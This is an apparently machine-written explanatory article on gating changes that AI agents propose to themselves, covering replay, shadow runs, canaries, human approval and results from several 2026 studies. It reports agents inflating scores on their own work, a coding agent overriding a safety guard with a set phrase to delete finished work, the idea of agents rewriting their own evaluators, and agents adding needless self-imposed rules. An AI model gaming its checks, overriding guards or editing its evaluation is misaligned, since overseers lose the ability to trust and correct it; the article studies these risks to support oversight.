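# Promotion gates for changes that AI systems propose to themselves: replay, shadow runs, canaries and human approval

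## What a promotion gate is and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, calling other software, and writing and running code. The model reads the results before it chooses the next step. Some agents also propose lasting changes to themselves. A *promotion gate* is the set of checks and decisions that such a change must pass before it becomes part of the version people use. The version under test does not control the gate.

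Engineers have long put ordinary software through gates of this kind, and the theory of self-improving machines has included a far stricter one since 2003. But agents now write many more edits for themselves. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 108 methods by which programming agents learn from their own work. Two date from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, with the third quarter still incomplete. They chose the papers by hand, so the counts are only a rough guide to research activity, and they don't show whether the methods work.

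### What an agent can change about itself

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as the model's weights (the numbers set by training) coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Engineers now often call this scaffold the *harness*.

All of these parts can change. An agent can add a line to its standing instructions or write a note into its memory. It can turn a successful piece of work into a skill, which is a procedure stored for later use, or rewrite a tool's code. It can revise its decision strategy, such as the rule for when to retry and when to hand a problem to a person. Its experience can also serve as training data for new weights.

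*Self-modification* means a lasting change of this sort that the system itself proposed. Ren and colleagues distinguish an agent's configuration from its temporary state, the plans and working notes that it usually discards when a task ends. Changes to that temporary state are not lasting, so an agent that tries a second search term because the first found nothing has adapted, but it has not modified itself.

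How far a mistake spreads depends on which part changed. A misleading memory harms the tasks that retrieve it, while a bad rule about when to stop or what to verify affects every task run through the harness. Errors in weights are the hardest to trace, and restoring an older copy of the model discards every other change made since. The number of methods falls in the same order. Of the 108 methods, 51 change memory, skills and similar resources, 43 change how the agent organises its work, and 14 change weights. Zhou and colleagues also list 14 commercial and community products, none of which publicly documents updating its deployed model's weights from a user's own code. So a gate in 2026 mostly handles changes to text and code, which a person can at least read.

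### Why adoption is the step that matters

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers' questions about their parcels. The agent calls a small piece of lookup code that takes an order number and returns the order's status. The code requires the number exactly as the shop prints it, such as "AB-10482". When customers type "ab 10482", the lookup finds nothing, and the agent tells them the order does not exist.

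After a run of such failures, the agent writes a patch to its own lookup code. The new code ignores spaces, hyphens and capital letters. If it still finds no match, it returns the most recent order under the customer's e-mail address. Ignoring formatting is routine, but the e-mail fallback will sometimes return the wrong order for a customer who has several. It also searches by personal data that the tool did not use before.

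The patch can sit in a folder that no running agent loads without affecting anyone, but once the shop's system adopts it, every customer's question goes through it. Zhou and colleagues separate four moments, which come in order but can be far apart: the agent observes a failure, proposes a change, adopts it, and later reuses it. In their notation, the agent has a configuration A at round t, and experience produces a proposed configuration Ã. A gate operates only at the next step, where the configuration for round t+1 becomes Ã if someone or something accepts the proposal and otherwise remains A.

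An agent that adopts a change in the middle of a task can use fresh feedback at once, but its evidence comes from a single unfinished attempt. Waiting allows wider checks but delays the benefit. Zhou and colleagues think early adoption suits changes that are narrow in scope and easy to reverse. That seems right, though the shop's patch shows that a few lines of code can have a wide scope.

Success on the problem that prompted a change is weak evidence for adopting it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts this as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion": a change that worked locally has been shown to be useful there, but broader use requires separate permission. For example, the patch may fix every failed lookup that prompted it without settling whether a support tool should search by e-mail address at all. The paper also distinguishes permission to store something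 from authority to let it influence later decisions, so the shop may keep the patch on file without using it to serve customers.

Some evidence suggests that the worry is practical. In 15 of 60 runs of an experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, an agent wrote itself a rule against a violation that had never occurred, when harmless input happened to resemble a familiar rule. The loop could only add rules, so the useless rule stayed. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports a different failure. Of the 383 changes rejected on replay, 211 had fixed the failure that triggered them but damaged something else.

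### The stages, in order

The agent's patched version is the *candidate*, and the version now answering customers is the *incumbent*. *Promotion* makes the candidate the version that future runs use. The process usually has five stages, plus a sixth used only if needed.

The patch starts as a proposal. The system records it along with the failures that prompted it, and the current version keeps running unchanged. From this point the patch should stay fixed. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that if anyone uses a test result to improve the patch, the improved version needs new test cases, because the old ones have influenced its design.

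The next step is *replay*. The shop runs the candidate on recorded past cases and blocks or simulates every outside effect, so that no message goes out and no refund goes through. The recordings include the failed lookups and some *protected cases*, which the incumbent handles well and the candidate must not make worse. A good protected case would be one where a customer with three open orders asked about the oldest and got the right answer.

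In a *shadow run*, the candidate receives copies of live inputs, but customers see only the incumbent's answers. The shop can then compare the two versions on current questions. A *canary* is the first stage at which users receive the candidate's answers. It is limited to a small share of users or traffic, ideally people who have agreed to it. The name comes from the canaries that miners once carried to detect gas.

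An *approver*, often called the administrator, then decides whether to permit promotion. If the promoted version later causes problems, *rollback* returns the system to an earlier one. Lonkar points out that restoring the old configuration does not undo what the agent has already done, such as telling a customer about the wrong parcel.

| Stage | Inputs | Is anyone affected? | Question to settle |
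|---|---|---|---|
| Inert proposal | The edit and the failures that prompted it | No | What exactly would change, and why? |
| Replay | Recorded past cases, with outside effects blocked or simulated | No | Does the candidate fix the failures and leave protected cases intact? |
| Shadow run | Copies of live inputs | Users see no difference, though a second system handles their data | Does the candidate cope with current inputs? |
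| Canary | Live requests from a small share of users | Yes, those users | What happens when people rely on the output? |
| Approval | Evidence from the earlier stages | Not until promotion takes effect | Should everyone get this version? |
| Rollback | Monitoring data and a saved earlier version | Everyone who uses the system | Can the old version return, and what damage will remain? |

A promotion gate exists to prevent *false acceptance*, which means promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or is worse. A gate can also reject a good patch, in which case customers are still told that their orders do not exist. A stricter gate usually makes fewer false acceptances but rejects more good patches.

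The order of the stages is a convention, and organisations vary it. Lonkar's scheme has four states (candidate, audit-passed, canary, committed) and puts any required human approval among the checks before the canary, which makes sense where even a small release could do harm. He also suggests that a canary on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, while an agent that alters records may need a shadow run or case-by-case approval instead. His paper gives a useful overview of the problem, but its only experiment is a statistical simulation that involves no real agent.

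Products often have much less than the full sequence. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line programming agent, doesn't apply the memories and skills it automatically extracts until the user approves them. Anthropic's Claude Code writes project memories without prior approval, but users can inspect and edit them afterward.

### The ancestry in software release

Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. Long before agents wrote patches, teams had to decide whether a new version that passed its automated tests should go straight to users. Jez Humble's *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010) distinguishes two practices that people still confuse. Under continuous deployment, a team releases every build that passes its tests. Under continuous delivery, the team is always able to release any build within seconds or minutes, and the business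 decides when to do so.

Continuous deployment therefore requires continuous delivery, but continuous delivery doesn't require continuous deployment. To test whether a team practises continuous delivery, Humble asks whether it could switch to continuous deployment if it chose. The team would need a complete test suite, a demonstration in an environment like the real one, and a fully automated path to release, so the person who decides whether to release isn't there to make up for poor testing. According to Martin Fowler's page *Continuous Delivery*, teams usually leave this decision to a person because the business prefers a slower pace of release. Humble adds that releasing every build makes little sense in some cases, such as when software is tied to a change in hardware, or when a vendor wants to support only a few versions of a packaged product.

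A promotion gate with an approver applies continuous delivery to an agent's edits of itself, and automatic promotion applies continuous deployment. Humble also notes that a team can deploy software without releasing it. The team can run a new version in parallel on its production machines without affecting users, and shadow runs rely on this separation of deployment from release.

The analogy fails in a few places, as Lonkar's account of why adoption is difficult shows. An agent's next proposal may depend on how its earlier ones scored, so over many rounds the proposals can drift towards whatever the tests reward. A change may also alter how the evidence is later produced, for example by changing the format of the output that an automatic evaluator reads. Human programmers sometimes do these things too, but they write fewer patches, and a colleague can ask them what they were trying to achieve.

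### The Gödel machine, and the turn from proof to tests

The second source of the idea was theoretical work on programs that modify themselves. Such programs existed by the early 1980s, but people decided which changes to keep. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could generate, modify and test its own rules of thumb. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber made the criticism that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules, a point repeated by Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others developed the success-story algorithm, an early form of automatic rollback that undid a learner's changes to itself when they failed to speed up its long-run gain in reward.

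*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) then proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a computer that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, the statements from which proofs may begin. These describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present time t to the end of the machine's life T, or E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]. The resources used for computation, including the search for proofs, are also taken into account.

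The proof searcher then pairs each possible rewrite with an attempted proof. It stops when it finds a valid proof that making the paired rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine executes the rewrite only after finding this proof, and the rewrite may replace the proof searcher as well.

A rewrite has to beat "leaving the program as it is", and the value of that option includes the chance that the unchanged machine would keep searching and find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching. This means false acceptance cannot occur if the axioms are true.

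Requiring a proof means missing a very large number of improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it. Schmidhuber accepts that, even with unlimited computing power, his machine must therefore ignore a beneficial change if it cannot prove the benefit. A realistic machine must also ignore changes whose proofs would take too long. For the online shop, somebody would first have to write axioms for how customers mistype order numbers and what they do after a wrong answer, before the search for a proof could even begin.

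Current systems use test results instead of the proof Schmidhuber required. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps rewritten versions of an agent according to their scores on programming tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that 99 of their 108 methods use the outcomes of running code to build or select changes, while five use human judgments. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), a paper on agents that diagnose failures in computer systems, treats a proposed change as "a hypothesis, not yet an improvement" until it has passed tests on a separate copy of the harness.

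Using tests instead of a proof makes self-modification feasible but gives up most of what the proof guaranteed. A passing test covers only the behaviour someone thought to check, on the cases they collected. It also doesn't make it safe for the system to rewrite the part that evaluates its changes, which the Gödel machine could do safely because it needed a proof first. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which agents kept giving their own work near-perfect scores while their performance on hidden tasks stayed low or fell. In those experiments, results improved across all six models when the decision to accept or reject was kept external. This is the best practical reason to run the gate outside the candidate's control.

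Some researchers want to recover part of the lost guarantee with statistics. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a rule for adopting changes that is reliable with high probability, and Lonkar bounds the chance of ever accepting a candidate that misses its targets. Both results hold only under stated assumptions about how the test cases are drawn.

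## What a proposal contains and how it is kept from taking effect

Before the online shop tests its agent's patch, it needs a record of what the agent wants to change and why. It also needs to be sure that the patch can't reach a customer in the meantime.

### The proposal record

The core of the record is the diff, a line-by-line listing of what differs between the candidate and the incumbent. A summary won't do, because "more tolerant order lookup" is a truthful description of the patch that leaves out the search by e-mail address. The record also needs the failures that prompted the change, the agent's predictions, any new permissions, a version identifier, and the version to restore if promotion goes wrong. With invented numbers, the record for the patch might look like this:

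| Entry | The shop's patch |
|---|---|
| Version | lookup-15, a change to lookup-14 (the incumbent) |
| Difference | 1. Ignore spaces, hyphens and capitals in order numbers. 2. If nothing matches, return the most recent order under the customer's e-mail address. |
| Failures behind it | 38 conversations in which the tool found no order, although the order existed |
| Suspected cause | The tool compares order numbers character by character |
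| Predicted fixes | All 38 conversations |
| Predicted regressions | None expected |
| New permissions | Search orders by e-mail address |
| Rollback target | lookup-14, with the settings and search index it used |
| State | Proposed |

The patch combines two changes with very different risks, and the shop has to accept both or neither. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites the harness of a second agent that does programming tasks. The first agent has to save each logical change as a separate step in the version history. Under that rule, the shop could accept the formatting fix and refuse the e-mail fallback.

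The entry for permissions shouldn't depend on the agent's description of its own change. A program can compare the tools and data that the current and proposed versions use. Lonkar makes permission checks mandatory, along with limits on network access and computing resources, and no improvement in task scores can offset a failure. He would let a trained classifier help sort cases, but not serve as the only barrier where a violation is unacceptable.

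The version identifier has to cover the whole configuration, because the effect of an edit depends on what else the agent has installed. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding each part of their finished harness to the original separately. New memory raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, new tools by 3.3, and new middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. So a test of lookup-15 is evidence about that exact combination of parts, and an approval should name the same combination.

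### How well agents predict the effects of their own edits

Lin and colleagues built a system that requires a prediction of what each edit will do. After each round of tests, the rewriting agent reads an analysis of the failures, edits the harness and fills in a change manifest. Each entry lists the files changed, the pattern of failure, the tasks the agent expects to fix, the tasks it might break, and why it chose to edit, for example, a tool instead of the prompt. The manifest has no field for permissions. In the next round, the system compares the predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work.

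The experiment ran for ten rounds on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, with two attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. However, the experiment used the same tasks to guide the edits and to measure the gain. On 500 software-repair tasks from another benchmark, the rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

Lin and colleagues then checked the predictions over nine rounds. In the table, precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted.

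| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the fixes but only one in nine regressions. Some of those regressions may have been unpredictable, since a task with two attempts can fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust "None expected" in the shop's record. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists improving a harness without regressions among the open problems.

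Predicted fixes are more useful. The shop can use them to choose which cases to examine first, and because the agent commits to them before the test, it can't adjust its claim to fit the result. Unpredicted fixes can also be informative. In the first round, the agent expected a set of new prompt rules to fix 14 tasks. The edits from that round also fixed a database-recovery task that wasn't on its list, which suggests that the rules applied beyond the failures that prompted them.

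### Keeping the candidate inert

A candidate is inert if no live process will load it. The simplest arrangement is to store it as a separate copy and have the running agent load only the version named in a protected setting. Promotion then means changing that setting, which the agent has no permission to do. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a design for upgrading systems with AI components, has a "registered" state for candidates that exist in the version registry but can't execute on the active path.

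Even checking that the candidate loads requires isolation. In Python, importing a file runs its top-level statements, so a faulty patch could do damage before anyone calls the lookup function. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes agents that build new capabilities as they work, runs this check in a separate interpreter. But its system may then activate the candidate provisionally, before testing whether it does its job. That order may suit an agent experimenting within a single task, but in the shop, customers would receive answers from an untested e-mail fallback.

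An isolated copy can still cause harm if it has live credentials (working passwords and keys to other systems). While the patch waits, it needs no access to the real order database, and tests can use a copy of the data with a separate key. The system from Lin and colleagues runs each attempt at a task in a fresh sandbox (a disposable, closed-off computing environment), so side effects from one task can't reach another. But every component, including code the agent has just written, can read a live key to the language model service. An organisation that copied this design would at least want to cap spending on that key and monitor what the code sends to the service.

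The shop should also avoid hot-swapping, which means replacing code inside a session that is already running. A conversation that starts on lookup-14 should finish on lookup-14. Otherwise the customer may get two different answers to the same question, and the shop may not be able to tell which version gave the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues want monitoring to attribute later failures and gains to the version in use at the time, which is much easier if each session uses only one version.

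A fixed sequence of states stops a candidate from skipping a stage. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, a candidate moves from registered to validated, sandboxed, shadowed and finally active, and it can also be rejected, demoted or rolled back. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a scheme for agents on Amazon's cloud platform, sets out the evidence required for each step. An agent leaves the draft state when it meets thresholds that include a correctness score of at least 0.90 and a harm rate below 5%. To be published, it must keep meeting them over repeated evaluations, and a person must sign off.

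The designs differ on whether a version may move backwards. The Amazon scheme returns a published agent to draft after a critical failure, such as a data breach. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) only lets a revision move forward through draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived, and every step requires an explicit decision. The one-way rule seems better for self-modification. If lookup-15 fails after release, its history should still show the failed release, and the repaired patch should enter as lookup-16 with no test results.

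### What the proposer must not be able to edit

The gate needs protection too, because an agent that can edit its own test can pass without improving. The shop's agent should have no write access to the evaluator that scores its answers, the recorded test cases, the gate's rules, the approval record, or the error budget. The error budget is the total risk of false acceptance the shop will tolerate over a series of candidates. An agent that could raise it would get weaker patches accepted even if the tests stayed the same.

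In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the rewriting agent could write only inside one folder. The verifier, the records of past runs, the program that logged the coding agent's actions and the model's settings were all read-only. This blocked shortcuts such as disabling the verifier, swapping in another model or raising the score by giving the model more reasoning time. The rewriting agent's prompt also prohibited things that file permissions can't prevent, such as writing solutions to particular tasks into the harness. A model can ignore such prohibitions, so someone still has to read the diff.

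A promotion gate is weak if the proposer can override it, and a guard in the same experiment had this weakness. The rewriting agent had added the guard to the coding agent's command-line tool to block commands that would destroy finished work, but the coding agent could override it by attaching a set phrase to its command. On one task, the coding agent got a web server running correctly, then used the phrase to delete the page it had just published, on the grounds that this left things clean for grading, and it failed the task. The next version of the guard refused such commands outright.

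Some changes to the protected parts are legitimate. A test case may expect a delivery time that the shop no longer offers, and the agent may be the first to notice. The agent can report the problem, but the shop must decide on the correction separately. If the shop adopted a patch and an edited test together, a pass wouldn't show whether the patch was good or the test had become easier.

Changing a test or rule also affects how earlier results should be read. *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (2026) treats any change to a governed component as the start of a new governance state. If the gate's policy changes, the existing evidence is judged again under the new policy before the search for improvements resumes.

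Some researchers see fixed parts as a limit that self-improving systems should eventually overcome. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. They argue that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify everything, including how it evaluates new versions and chooses which version to build on. But their main experiments kept both processes fixed to isolate the effect of the self-modification.

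The system still made large gains, which suggests that an agent doesn't need control of its own evaluation to improve this much. Its success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper rose from zero to 71%, although it started at zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

### Predicting an edit's effect before it runs

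Testing edits takes time and money, so some researchers screen them first. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) screens them with a linear score. Each run begins by measuring the results of 96 edits. A language model converts the text of each edit into a long list of numbers, which a random projection reduces to eight. The success rate of the version being edited is the ninth number. The method then fits the score, v = w·X + b, where X contains the nine numbers, w their weights and b a constant. After that, the agent writes eight edits at a time, and the system runs only the one with the highest score.

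The score predicts measured results only weakly, with a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. With GPT-4o, an older model, the final agents solved 87.0% of held-out programming problems, compared with 84.2% when the score ignored the content of the edits, a difference of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.65 to 5.01). The selection method of an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 85.1%, and the interval for that comparison includes zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods performed almost equally. The screening also requires a lot of testing, since measuring the first 96 edits used about two thirds or more of each run's test budget.

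Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, use forecasts more cautiously. They add a predictor called the Improvement Dynamics Model to HyperAgents, the system of Zhang and colleagues. The predictor is a program that gives a language model the proposed diff and the history of earlier edits. For each coding task, it estimates the chances that the changed agent will solve it, get it wrong, fail to finish or produce no patch. These estimates give a predicted overall score, ŷ. The meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise its draft if

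ŷ − b < y,

where y is the score of the version being edited and b is the amount by which the predictor has been overestimating on average. The system then evaluates the edit, whatever the final forecast.

The initial agent solved 16.3% of 166 held-out coding tasks. Over five runs, the median gain was 5.4 points for HyperAgents alone, to about 22%, and 13.3 points with the predictor, to about 30%. The predictor also raised average use from 49 million to 170 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. With equal token budgets, HyperAgents scored 10.9% higher with the predictor than without it on a measure of performance over the whole run.

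Much of the gain may come from having the agent reconsider its work. Xie and colleagues also ran a version in which the meta agent reconsidered every draft once, without a forecast. Across all the agents that each run produced, the average success rate on ten preliminary tasks was 17.0% for plain HyperAgents, 29.3% with reconsideration alone and 29.5% with the predictor. Forecasts did seem to help when the meta agent used one to revise every draft, which raised the rate to 36.5%. But on the main performance measure, the interval for the predictor's advantage over reconsideration alone includes zero.

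One successful forecast was for a draft with a syntax error. The predictor gave an 88% chance that each task would end unfinished, the meta agent repaired the error, and the new version solved 11 tasks. A syntax check would have found the same error with very little computation, so a gate should run such checks before it runs a forecast.

The meta agent can also rewrite the predictor, but only in a separate phase. The system discards any predictor edits the meta agent makes while working on the task agent. The old predictor stays in use until a new one makes better task forecasts on the next five edits without getting worse at predicting overall scores. A change to an evaluator needs a separate decision, and this process is a small automated version of that.

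The effect of a wrong prediction depends on how the system uses it. In the work of Darzi and colleagues, a good edit that gets a low score is never run, so nobody discovers the mistake. In the work of Xie and colleagues, a false alarm uses tokens on a revision and may lead the meta agent to spoil a good draft, while a missed fault wastes one evaluation. In the system of Lin and colleagues, an unforeseen regression shows up in the next round of tests, and the system can then revert the edit.

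If a promotion gate used forecasts to skip tests, users would be exposed to faults that the tests could have caught. For example, if the shop skipped its protected cases because the forecast was "None expected", a customer with several open orders might be the first to find the fault in the e-mail fallback. The shop could reasonably use a forecast to choose which patches to test first, or to send one back for revision, as long as it still runs every protected case before promotion.

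## Replay on recorded cases

Replay gives the shop its first measurements of how lookup-15 compares with lookup-14, without exposing customers to the new version.

### From a recording to a verdict

For a recording to be useful, the shop has to save the customer's messages, every call the agent made to a tool, each tool's reply, the agent's version and the date, since an answer such as "arriving tomorrow" depends on the date. The shop also needs to know the right answer, which may require somebody to look up the order afterwards.

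The shop then replaces each tool that touches the outside world with a stub, a stand-in that returns a prepared reply. A stub for refunds returns a success message without moving money and records the candidate's request, so the comparison can cover attempted actions as well as written answers. Because the patch changes the lookup code, the shop has to stub the order database underneath that code. If it stubbed the lookup tool itself, the recorded "not found" would come back every time and the new code would never run.

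Next, the shop runs both versions on the same cases. The incumbent needs a fresh run because its recorded results are a biased baseline. An agent built on a language model can fail a case today and solve it tomorrow, and the recorded failures were collected because they failed. Suppose lookup-14 would solve one in three of these cases on a second try, because the model sometimes tidies the order number before it calls the tool. A patch that did nothing would then seem to fix a third of the failures. Protected cases have the opposite bias. They were collected because the incumbent did well on them, so some will come out worse on any second run. Rerunning the incumbent removes both biases, and running each version several times reduces the remaining noise.

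The comparison can use exact checks where there is one right answer, such as the order number the agent looked up. To judge tone or completeness, the shop would probably use a second language model, which will make mistakes of its own.

### When the candidate leaves the record

A recording contains responses only to the calls that the incumbent made. In one of the 38 failed conversations, lookup-14 searched the database for "ab 10482" and got nothing. Lookup-15 searches for "AB10482", and the recording has no response to that search. If the stub returns "not found", a good fix looks like a failure, but if it returns the right order, the replay can't show whether the real database would have found it.

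The customer's recorded replies have the same problem. In the recording, the customer's next message is angry because the agent has just denied that the order exists. That message makes no sense if the candidate has found the parcel. The recording is reliable only until the candidate first departs from it, which usually happens early when an agent takes dozens of steps.

For a tool that only reads data, the best remedy is a copy of the database as it stood at the time of the conversation. The copy can answer any query, including new ones. It takes up storage, and the shop has to match each case to the right date, or a parcel that was late in March will show up as delivered.

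Some tools can't be copied for a replay because they depend on too much of the outside world. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' replies. They worked with about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their replies, and read-only versions of network services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

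That test checks whether the replies look real, but a realistic reply can still be wrong. A simulated database might return a plausible order that no customer placed. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when the simulator must invent the most.

The remaining option is to stop the replay where the candidate departs from the recording. A team can then score only the candidate's next reply, or mark the case as inconclusive and look for other evidence. Counting inconclusive cases as passes would favour the candidates that changed the most.

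### What replay caught in 16 runs

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, by Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, reports the fullest trial of replay as a gate on self-modification. Their agents write behavioural rules for themselves in plain language, and a program the agents can't edit controls which rules are kept. An evaluator scores each turn of a session. If the scores stall or drop, and a closer check of the latest step confirms a fault, the system saves the session as a case and posts a notice. The agent can then read the notice and propose a rule.

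Replay uses at most three cases of the failure that prompted the rule and at most two protected cases. Each case has scores from 0 to 1 on several metrics, such as task completion and the correctness of tool calls. If Δ is the score on replay minus the recorded score, the rule becomes permanent when

Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target metric in at least one failure case, and

Δ > −0.05 on every metric in every replayed case.

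A drop of 0.05 on any metric leads to rejection, however large the gain elsewhere.

The experiment consisted of 16 pairs of runs, one for each combination of four models and four task sets. In each pair, one run used the self-modifying system and the other used the same agent without it. The models were the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The task sets were 168 tasks in everyday apps from the AppWorld benchmark, 10 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench.

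The agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate promoted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. The gate decided 803 of these cases by replay, promoting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Among those 383 rules, 172 hadn't helped with their own trigger. The other 211 are the rules mentioned earlier, which fixed their trigger but did damage elsewhere. One of them cut a task-completion score by 0.60.

In total, 631 rules, including the 420 that were promoted, improved results on the failures that triggered them. A third of the 631 did detectable damage, and a gate that checked only the triggering failure would have promoted all 211 of those. I think this is the strongest published reason for keeping protected cases.

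The true rate of damage could be higher than a third, because the system uses only two protected cases and picks them without checking whether they are relevant to the rule. It also saves only sessions with a confirmed fault, so the protected cases cover only behaviour that went right in sessions where something else went wrong. It would never save the session of the customer with three open orders who got the right answer.

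The rate could also be lower, because the system compares the replay with the recorded score and does not run the incumbent again. Some of the 211 drops and 420 gains may therefore be due to chance. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that differences near the margin can reflect sampling variation, but they did not repeat replays to see whether the verdicts held. The judging models also made errors during development. They marked agents down for using the system's own read-only tools, and 14% of a sample of their explanations cited those calls as a fault. Clearer instructions to the judges reduced that share to 0.17%.

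### The forward trial

When replay is unavailable or inconclusive, the system runs a forward trial instead. The new rule stays in force for three more sessions, and the system counts those in which the failure recurs. The rule becomes permanent if the failure disappears or its rate falls by at least 0.05.

This test is much easier to pass. When the system has no history, it assumes that the failure used to occur in every session, so one clean session out of three is enough. If the failure actually occurs in half of all sessions, a useless rule will pass seven times out of eight. The forward trial also has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to anything else.

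On Terminal-Bench, replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment for every candidate, so the system used only forward trials and promoted all 70 rules that the agents proposed. According to the paper, forward trials decided every case that replay did not, which would make them responsible for 824 of the 1,244 promotions. Replay accounted for 58% to 92% of individual validation events on the other benchmarks, but the paper cautions that validation events and promotions don't correspond one to one. On either count, many permanent rules were never tested against a protected case.

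### Rules that pass one at a time

GPT-5.6 Luna's run on AppWorld shows a failure that testing changes one at a time can miss. Every permanent rule had passed the gate, yet the self-modifying agent went from scoring 0.017 higher than its unmodified twin in the first quarter of the run to 0.016 lower in the last. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the model's input text per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times the twin's.

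Tayebati and colleagues suggest that a large collection of rules may compete for the model's attention, or that rules that work individually may conflict when combined. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding rules did not always hurt performance. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 and stayed ahead of its twin in every quarter.

To guard against accumulation, the system replayed all the saved cases under all the active rules and checked for a drop of at least 0.05 on a single case. Luna's decline was a smaller loss spread over many tasks, most of which were not among the saved cases. A gate could limit the number of active rules or periodically compare the full set with a version that has none, though neither was tried in the experiment.

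The self-modifying agent had the higher average task-completion score in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 on the retail tasks. The whole setup cost $304, 1.72 times the $177 for the unmodified agents, and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mostly because each turn waited for the evaluator.

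These comparisons show what the agents gained from writing rules with a gate in place, but not what the gate itself contributed, because Tayebati and colleagues never ran the same agents with every rule adopted immediately. The 211 rejections don't show the gate's contribution either. An agent that had kept an early bad rule would have met different failures and written different rules afterwards, and the extra good rules might have outweighed the damage.

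### A second gate on cases the change has not seen

*From General Agents to RCA Experts*, by Huang, Lyu and colleagues, includes a comparison of this kind. After a batch of diagnoses, the paper's fault-finding system, OpsHarness, proposes additions, updates or deletions to its stored knowledge and tools, then tests these changes in two steps.

The first gate tests the proposal on the cases that prompted it. Accuracy must not fall, the average number of tokens may rise by no more than 5%, and at least one of the two must improve. The second gate uses cases that played no part in the proposal. Before each round, the system groups its past cases by type of fault and by date and draws a sample from every group, so that a change prompted by network failures is also tested on memory and disk failures. The same limits on accuracy and tokens apply at this gate, but neither has to improve.

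To measure what the gates add, Huang and colleagues ran three versions through the same stream of cases with four different models. One never changed itself. Another promoted any proposal that helped its source cases, a policy that would have let through the 211 harmful rules in the other study. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses in the last of 12 periods, averaged over the models.

| Version of OpsHarness | Correct diagnoses in the last period |
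|---|---|
| No self-modification | 43% |
| Self-modification, checked on source cases only | 33% |
| Self-modification with both gates | 83% |

So self-modification with the weaker check did worse than no self-modification. In one round, after failing on several network faults, the agent proposed giving network anomalies more weight. The change helped on those cases, but in the next period the system began blaming the network for processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly. With DeepSeek-V4, accuracy under the weaker check peaked at 40% and then fell to zero.

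The full system found the right cause in 59.0% of later cases kept out of the whole process, compared with 41.4% without self-modification and 36.1% for a general-purpose agent on its own. The gates rejected 37% of proposals. Testing used about 1.55 million tokens per round, roughly twice as many as writing the proposals did.

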